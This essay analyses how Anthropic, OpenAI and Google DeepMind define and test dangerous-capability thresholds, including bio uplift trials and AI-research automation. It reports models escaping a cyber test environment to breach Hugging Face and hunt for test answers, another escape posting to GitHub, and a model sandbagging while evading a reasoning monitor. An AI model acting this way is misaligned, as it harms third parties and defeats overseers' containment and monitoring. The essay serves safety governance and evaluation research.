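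The two companies made different decisions about persuasion despite agreeing on some of the facts. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It therefore argues against costly security for model weights, but keeps the capability on the list. OpenAI treated the need for a response by society as a reason to handle persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind's approach has an advantage because a company that keeps testing will have some warning if models become too persuasive for society to cope with. But Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially, so the threshold is a weaker commitment than its entry in the table might suggest.

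OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in 2026, in its document for regulators. The document defines levels for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it, at least for influence operations. This may be right, because a company can watch thousands of real accounts for coordinated campaigns, whereas a laboratory study of persuasion is weak evidence about an election. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and it does not cover a model that manipulates the company's own staff before release.

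### The disagreement over cyber attacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both had formal cyber thresholds since their first frameworks. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for the weights of models that reach its thresholds, because defenders can use AI as well.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks. The company explains the short list only in general terms, saying that the policy should concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Its usage rules and other research cover other concerns. Its high bar for a catastrophe may also be a reason, since most cyber attacks, including very expensive ones, do not destabilise global systems.

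Anthropic had already put safeguards on its models' cyber skills, and its dispute with the government in June 2026 was about those safeguards, so the omission doesn't mean it ignored the danger. But version 3.4 took effect one week after the dispute ended, and none of the five changes Anthropic lists for that version concerns cyber attacks. An outsider can't learn from the table what level of cyber ability would make Anthropic hold a model back.

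### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its security team had stopped the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had been testing the models' skill at cyber attacks in an isolated environment. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They also used a small number of accounts on other services.

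OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate escape that summer, disclosed one day earlier, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

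For the evaluation, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work. Its framework gave it a reason to, since testers can't tell whether a model is able to do a task if it refuses to try. Measuring a dangerous ability accurately therefore means removing some of the usual protection, and the test environment has to make up for the loss.

### Whether any threshold covered the incident

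OpenAI's cyber thresholds came closest, describing much of what went wrong more than a year in advance. In its 2025 explanation of the High level, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past isolation and monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. For the Critical level, it named its own infrastructure as a possible target.

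At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. An evaluation is not a release, and on an ordinary reading it is not large-scale internal use either, so neither requirement applies to it. Security controls do apply during development, but Zvi Mowshowitz describes them as mainly protections against the theft of model weights.

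Only the Critical level required safeguards against the model's own conduct throughout development, and OpenAI gave no model that rating until September 2026. A company normally learns that a model is Critical by testing it, but here the harm happened during a test. The framework allowed OpenAI to act earlier, by treating a model with extreme caution if it forecast that the model would reach Critical, and by choosing a point during training for an early review. OpenAI's July account mentions the framework only in connection with a review to be held after the investigation.

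OpenAI's document for regulators was also in force. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, which fits the incident well. But OpenAI applies that document to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases". OpenAI also describes the document's levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

The other companies' thresholds did not bind OpenAI, but they show whether anyone else had prepared for this kind of event. Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness describes the ability involved well. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. The company must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable before an external release or a high-risk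 internal deployment, but explicitly not before further development. Anthropic's row on misalignment covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It is meant to prevent sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model looking for benchmark answers in an isolated test does not fit that description.

None of these thresholds was clearly meant to catch the incident. The companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophes, and this was not one. OpenAI also says its other safety work covers smaller harms. But the damage stayed limited partly because the models were looking only for test answers and partly because Hugging Face noticed them. The models would have had the same ability to break into another company's production systems if they had been looking for something more dangerous.

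OpenAI has since moved its attention to earlier stages of development. By August it was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, beginning with containment during research.

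### Types of omission

Some lists left out known dangers. Anthropic's omitted cyber attacks, for example, and OpenAI's omitted persuasion after April 2025. Both companies knew about the danger and chose to leave it out. The clearest failure so far involved a danger that OpenAI had already written down, although critics of the frameworks have worried most about harms that nobody has imagined. Three years is a short record, and an unimagined harm that develops slowly could be under way without anyone having connected it to AI.

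Other thresholds cover the right capability but were written for the wrong actor. Companies wrote their cyber thresholds largely with human attackers in mind, and the main safeguards, which filter requests and check who may use the model, do little when the model acts without an attacker. Company insiders are a similar gap. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must stop, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. Google DeepMind considers background checks and limits on access sufficient for now. For AI that can automate research, however, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against misuse by any insider, including a company's chief executive.

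A threshold can also name the right capability but trigger a response too late in development. The Hugging Face incident involved both this mistake and the assumption about actors, since the models acted before any deployment and on their own.

Each omission needs a different fix. A missing capability needs a threat model and new tests, which may take years to develop. If the threshold assumes the wrong actor, the existing tests may still be useful, but the company needs other safeguards. If the response comes too late, the company has to move it to an earlier stage. When the danger arises during testing, the company can't wait for the test result, so it must either contain every frontier model from the start or act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

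## Turning a described ability into a test

Once a company has named a capability, it has to choose a test and decide what result would show that a model has it. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. Nobody can test that directly, because it would require giving a model to people with that background and seeing whether they obtained and used a weapon. Testers instead replace the description in stages with something they can measure, and they lose some information at each stage.

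### From a sentence to a pass mark

Testers begin with a threat model. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic imagined attackers with funding, up to a year to spend and initially no specialist training. It would compare what they could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. This is easier to work with than the original sentence, but it leaves out attackers who have some training and no money, or who are willing to spend three years. It also leaves "significantly" undefined. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out a similar gap in OpenAI's equivalent, where it's unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

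Testers then look for the bottleneck, the missing skill that stops such people today. Anthropic keeps a list of the weapons-related abilities that concern it and treats the list as sensitive, though it planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The secrecy is sensible, but it means the public can read the threshold without knowing what Anthropic tests for. Dividing the problem into bottlenecks also hides how they combine. An attacker who gets past one obstacle with a model's help may still be stuck at the next, while a model that removes no single obstacle might make the whole project feasible by helping a little at every stage.

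Suppose the bottleneck is working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Testers can write a proxy test made up of questions about failed procedures, have experts check the answers, and count how many the model gets right. A high score shows that the model knows the answers, but a novice might not ask the right question or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice. A trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model would be closer to the real situation, but it would take much longer and cover only a few procedures.

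The result also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic's first policy counted any ability that testers could bring out with extra training and tools costing less than 1 percent of the original training run, or less than $1 million for a $100 million model. In October 2024 the company dropped the figure and asked testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but a reader who sees only a poor score can't tell how much of it is due to weak elicitation.

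Somebody then has to choose a pass mark. Anthropic's first policy set one for autonomy, a 50 percent aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. For its model Claude 3, the company set the threshold at passing half the tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in one attempt out of ten. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, points out that this is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. A model could reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5 percent, if it succeeded 10 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. If a real operation required five tasks in a row, each with a 10 percent success rate, a model with one attempt at each would complete it once in 100,000 tries. If it could repeat each task until it worked, it would need about 50 attempts in total and would nearly always finish. The risk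 depends on whether a failed attempt uses up resources or alerts anyone, which the score doesn't measure.

Finally, people weigh the results. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Under the 2025 policy, staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. I think that is the right default, but outsiders can't learn from a yes-or-no decision how far below the threshold the model was.

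A written test probably overstates what a novice could do with the model, while weak elicitation understates what the model can do. These errors might cancel out, but the only way to check is to run the experiment that the test was meant to replace.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to measure. AI research should be easier to test, since Anthropic employs researchers and can watch how much of their work its models do. The table gives the main wordings since 2023.

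| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A 50 percent aggregate success rate on a list of autonomy tasks |
| October 2024 | The ability to significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automating a junior, remote research job at the company. AI R&D-5: causing a dramatic acceleration, with two average years of growth in a single year |
| February 2026 | Wording that included compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
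| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, except that the new rate must also be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without such contributions |

The 2023 tasks tested for early signs that a model could gather resources and survive on its own if no human tried to stop it. They did not test its ability to do AI research. The threshold was easy to apply because it was already a score. But the tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic later replaced them with software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It replaced them before changing the policy, although on one reading of the old text it should have changed the policy first.

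In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, and the lower one now described a researcher's job. The company didn't have to test for the whole job, because a model that can't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks presumably can't replace a researcher either. Anthropic therefore treated failure at those tasks as enough to rule out both levels. The test is efficient as long as models fail it, but once they pass, it doesn't show how much further they have to go.

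Because AI R&D-4 required a model to *fully* automate the work, a model that did nine-tenths of every junior researcher's work could speed up the whole company without reaching the threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The current text sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first still requires that models could fully replace human researchers, now the entire research staff, for up to five times what the staff cost. If the staff cost $200 million a year, models that could do all their work for $1 billion would qualify. The second concerns a doubling in the pace of progress and can apply before models replace anybody. Testing a single model can't measure the pace of progress, so Anthropic has to look at a trend across several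 models and judge whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. The policy also no longer has a lower level such as AI R&D-4 to give an earlier warning, although Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

The July 2026 revision changes the result in a plausible case. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to 3-fold a year, but AI tools have kept it at its old pace of 9-fold. That is double the expected rate, because 3-fold annual growth takes two years to reach 9-fold. This satisfies the comparison in Anthropic's April text, but the July text also requires the pace to be double the old 9-fold pace. Anthropic added this requirement because, if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue without accelerating.

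That reasoning suits a threshold for runaway improvement, but it suits some of the safeguards in the same row of the table less well, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Those safeguards matter once models do much of a company's research, whether or not that research is speeding up. The July text was still in force on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

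### Why doubled progress means 81-fold growth

"Double the rate of progress" is easy to misread, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers raised the point. Its example uses effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. If computing power grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective scaling is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years of this progress in one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth rather than 18-fold.

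A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall well short of that. Suppose the extra productivity doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, while the supply of chips held compute growth to 3-fold. Effective scaling would then be 27-fold a year, only one and a half times the old rate. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their old rate. Doubling productivity might not even double the rate at which algorithms improve, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and may already have found the easiest improvements.

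Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective scaling had averaged 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training run. Two years of that growth came to roughly 1,000-fold, which became the mark for AI R&D-5. But the 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2, the baseline was about 24-fold and the mark should have been about 550-fold.

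The current pace is no easier to measure than the baseline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to a baseline of 9-fold a year, that range would run from 17-fold to 729-fold a year. The estimate also relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converting that index into effective scaling requires a further assumption about how the two are related.

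Benchmark trends also lag, because they show faster progress only after researchers have done the work behind it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Anthropic used that allowance in November 2026, when it determined from its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models that it had met the threshold. A forecast can give an earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders have less to check it against, and Anthropic had not published enough of its forecasting evidence for them to check this one.

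### OpenAI's research assistant

OpenAI set a different threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This describes an input to research, and a company could reach it long before its rate of progress doubled. The model also doesn't have to do anyone's whole job. One that wrote nearly all the code but couldn't choose a worthwhile experiment might well count as High, though it would have fallen short of Anthropic's AI R&D-4.

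OpenAI's level has the advantage of coming early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges that models below that level aren't frightening in this category. But the level is awkward to test. The natural experiment would give some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then compare how much they got done. This would be expensive and take months. Comparing today's researchers with their own 2024 baseline is cheaper, but becomes less reliable every year as people forget how they used to work and take on projects they would not have tried without the model.

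### Safety buffers and test intervals

Models keep improving while testers test them and engineers prepare safeguards, so Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer. The warning was meant to come while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. (Effective compute is the training compute that would have produced the same performance with a fixed method.) If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a 6-fold buffer lasts 12 × log 6 ÷ log *g* months. The table applies this formula to the growth rates in Anthropic's policies and adds two figures for the timing of tests.

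| Growth per year | A 6-fold buffer lasts | 4-fold growth takes | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 9-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 32-fold |

So a buffer that lasts about ten months at 9-fold growth lasts about five at 81-fold. In that time, the company has to wait for the next round of tests, run them and reach a decision (ideally in about a month, under the 2025 policy), and finish any remaining work on safeguards.

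The first policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this to a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown 4-fold or six months' worth of later improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated. The 4-fold trigger comes sooner when models improve faster, and always before a 6-fold buffer runs out. With a fixed interval of six months, 81-fold annual growth would mean a 9-fold improvement between tests, which exceeds the buffer. Anthropic measured later improvements in months because it had no way to convert them into effective compute, whereas the table includes progress of every kind.

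Anthropic chose to test less often because it found that testing every three months took time that teams should have spent improving their methods. Its last round under the three-month rule finished three days late, and the company said the delay allowed better elicitation. A good test every six months may well give more warning than a weak one every three, but only if the buffer is large enough to cover the longer gap.

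Choosing the score that triggers the alarm is harder than calculating how long the buffer lasts, because testers need to know what score to expect from a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. They can estimate this from smaller models if scores rise smoothly as models grow. But if an ability appears suddenly, a model just short of dangerous may score close to zero and not trigger the alarm.

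In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6-fold buffer. It said its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The new policy replaced the number with informal forecasts. This was more honest, but outsiders no longer had a margin they could check.

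Companies also need a margin for weak elicitation, since test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* proposes adding a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would reveal, and criticises OpenAI for not mentioning such a buffer. A company can't use the same margin to cover both weak elicitation and growth in effective compute. If better prompting would improve a model as much as a 3-fold increase in effective compute, a 6-fold buffer leaves only a factor of two for growth. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, that remaining margin lasts less than two months.

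### Saturated tests

A test saturates when models score so high that their scores no longer show how much they differ in ability. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and four successive models solve 10, 30, 48 and 49 of them. The third model is clearly better than the second. The fourth may be slightly better than the third, far better, or just luckier, and we can't tell which because the test has no harder tasks that only a much stronger model could solve. The fourth model may even have failed its one remaining task because the question was faulty.

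According to a blog post on Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though the post described the company as noticeably less sure than before.

Saturation is a particular problem for a test of a dangerous capability, because a company wants such a test mainly to rule the capability out. A model's failure at easy tasks is good evidence that it can't do something much harder, but once it passes them all, the threshold may be just above those tasks or far above them. Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed far too early if it treated a full score on its software tasks as proof of an automated researcher, but if it ignored the score, it would lose its main objective evidence about the model.

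Harder tests take longer to prepare, because trying out a several-week task on a human expert for comparison takes several weeks, and a new model may pass the test soon after it is finished. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

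A company can also ask its own staff how much of their work the models do. Anthropic cited results from such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR concluded that they were little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no in its summary of the results. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show progress sooner.

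## Deciding when the evidence is unclear

After testing a model, a company may conclude that the model has reached a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which companies usually express by writing that they cannot rule the threshold out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains all three verdicts. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks and had not reached the High level for AI self-improvement. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry. Astra had scored above the marks OpenAI watches for on three of the four tests for that level, but such scores can't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

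When a result is unclear, the company's default determines whether safeguards apply. If the company adds safeguards only after proof of danger, it releases the model without them. If safeguards are required until the company has shown that the model is below the threshold, they apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this stricter default, requiring higher protections until the company had found a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

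### Why unclear results became common

The default for unclear evidence made little difference at first, because models did badly enough on the tests to show that they hadn't reached the threshold. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but it also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

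Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its 2025 default required the stricter safeguards for every model in that zone until someone produced better evidence.

Caution can also affect how a company scores a test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten knowledge that laboratory work requires, and treated a score of 80 percent as indicating High capability. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. That is a reasonable upper bound, since someone who got past the refusals might obtain the answers. But scoring refusals this way can make a model with better safety training look more dangerous.

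### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but expected a later one might soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore started putting the standard in place ahead of time.

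Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 participants, one with only basic internet resources and another that could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no statistically significant difference.

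The planning trial was weak evidence that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The groups were small, and writing a plan does not require the materials, manual skill and persistence that an attacker would need. Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic tasks, and had seen no sign of uplift. But under its policy, Anthropic had to judge whether the model was still far below the threshold, and after the planning trial it could no longer say with confidence that it was.

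Anthropic left itself the option of removing the protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold, but its judgement became firmer instead. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version, so acknowledging that the model had reached the threshold did not require new ones.

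### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the High safeguards anyway.

The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. The testing group SecureBio tried it on ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

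OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refused requests. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts' strongest finding was therefore about people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's definition.

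OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, so a series of gains that each looked minor could carry a model across the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the last one, since no single gain may seem large enough to act on. But the argument applies equally to the next model, so a company that has accepted it once will find it hard to give a more capable model a lower rating. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month, and it was still giving models a precautionary High rating when it released Astra.

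### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addressed the uncertainty by testing novices in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

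The tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. The main measure was how many people completed all three.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
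| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

So few people finished that the main comparison provides little evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. The most plausible reading is that mid-2025 models helped novices a little.

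This may be partly because of how people used the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A company that had only the computer-based results would have drawn a much more worrying conclusion about what novices can do with AI.

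The study was also slow. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the study. Participants got access to GPT-5 in August, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic, which had helped sponsor a wet-lab study of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, wrote that month that the evidence was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

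Whether the trial rules anything out depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Given the trial's results, mid-2025 models are unlikely to give similar novices that much uplift. But OpenAI's definition of High requires only that a model "meaningfully help" a novice, and deciding whether a 1.4-fold uplift is meaningful requires choosing a threshold first.

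### Verdicts on AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, but acknowledged that this judgment was more subjective than it wanted. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless described the model as far from able to fully automate research and rated the risk as "very low".

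Anthropic then did much of what crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, which was to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The broader *Risk Report* considered dangers such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Doing this work anyway made the disputed verdict less important, but it was possible only because the required response was largely analysis and a document, and a company couldn't partly carry out a pause in the same way.

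In July 2026, Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the revised threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. The system card for Mythos 5.1 again put the model well below Anthropic's human researchers and rated the risk as low. In November, Anthropic determined from its overall pace of progress that it had met the threshold. These findings are compatible because a doubling of progress can meet the threshold before any model can replace the staff. But anyone following the comparisons with human researchers would have had little warning that Anthropic was about to meet it.

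OpenAI relied on a new set of tests to judge that Astra was below High for self-improvement. In one, the model had to solve 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to debug. Astra scored 78 percent, which OpenAI considered too low to indicate High capability. Astra was also better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI noted that this doesn't show it can run frontier-scale training.

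These tests measure only how often a model succeeds at single tasks, whereas OpenAI's definition of High concerns how much help a model gives each researcher. A researcher can run several agents at once and discard the failures, so even a model that often fails might help as much as one good engineer.

Testers who conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold are also assuming that it performed as well as it could. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 percent for its predecessor. Astra was following instructions, and it generally behaved better than the earlier model in OpenAI's other tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret.

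### What a wrong decision costs

A company might act on weak evidence in one case and refuse to in another partly because the possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless alarm does 1 unit of harm, through extra computing and blocked requests from legitimate scientists, and that missing a real crossing does 20. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harm is 1 × (1 − *p*) from acting and 20 × *p* from waiting. Acting does less expected harm when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The company should then apply the safeguards even if it thinks the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

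If the response is instead a pause that causes a loss of 10 units when needless, pausing has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above 10/30, or about 33 percent. In general, the company should act when *p* is above *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*), where *C* is the loss from a needless response and *B* is the net loss that the response prevents when the danger is real.

| Response | Cost if needless (*C*) | Net loss prevented (*B*) | Act above |
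|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Pause | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Pause that prevents half the loss, because rivals continue | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Pause that prevents a loss ten times as large | 10 | 200 | 5% |

ASL-3 resembles the top row. Anthropic designed its filters to block a narrow class of requests about weapons, and its tests suggested the filters would only moderately increase the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic later reported that it had implemented the whole standard alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be possible for higher levels.

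The bottom two rows show why precaution at those levels is contentious. Someone who thinks a careful company's pause would let a rival take over will want strong evidence before pausing, while someone who expects a missed crossing to be catastrophic will want to pause at 5 percent, just as for cheap safeguards. They could agree that the probability is 20 percent and still disagree about what to do, so a better test might not end their argument.

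Anthropic's treatment of novel weapons suggests that it doesn't apply the 2025 default everywhere. In February 2026 it rated the risk that its models would help people create new chemical or biological weapons as low, but with "substantial uncertainty". The only current measure it listed for this risk was continued monitoring, although Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections for other reasons. In 2025, uncertainty about known weapons had been enough to trigger a full set of new safeguards. Perhaps Anthropic thought the probability was much lower this time, or wanted stronger evidence before committing to a more expensive response. It published no probability, so outsiders can't tell which.

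Companies sometimes act on uncertain evidence even when doing so is costly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model, though it had not yet confirmed them in any model.

### Persuading people outside the company

A company that acts because it can't rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. Anthropic admits that this leaves "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry. Better evidence may not strengthen that case. A co-author of the wet-lab trial, writing for METR, reported that the results led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

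The same co-author replies that companies must decide both when to start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably, and that the two decisions need different amounts of evidence. A company that installs filters before a trial confirms the danger can also learn from attacks and complaints, and adjust the filters to block fewer legitimate scientific questions. On this view, a precautionary trigger succeeds if the safeguards are ready in time, even if nobody else follows.

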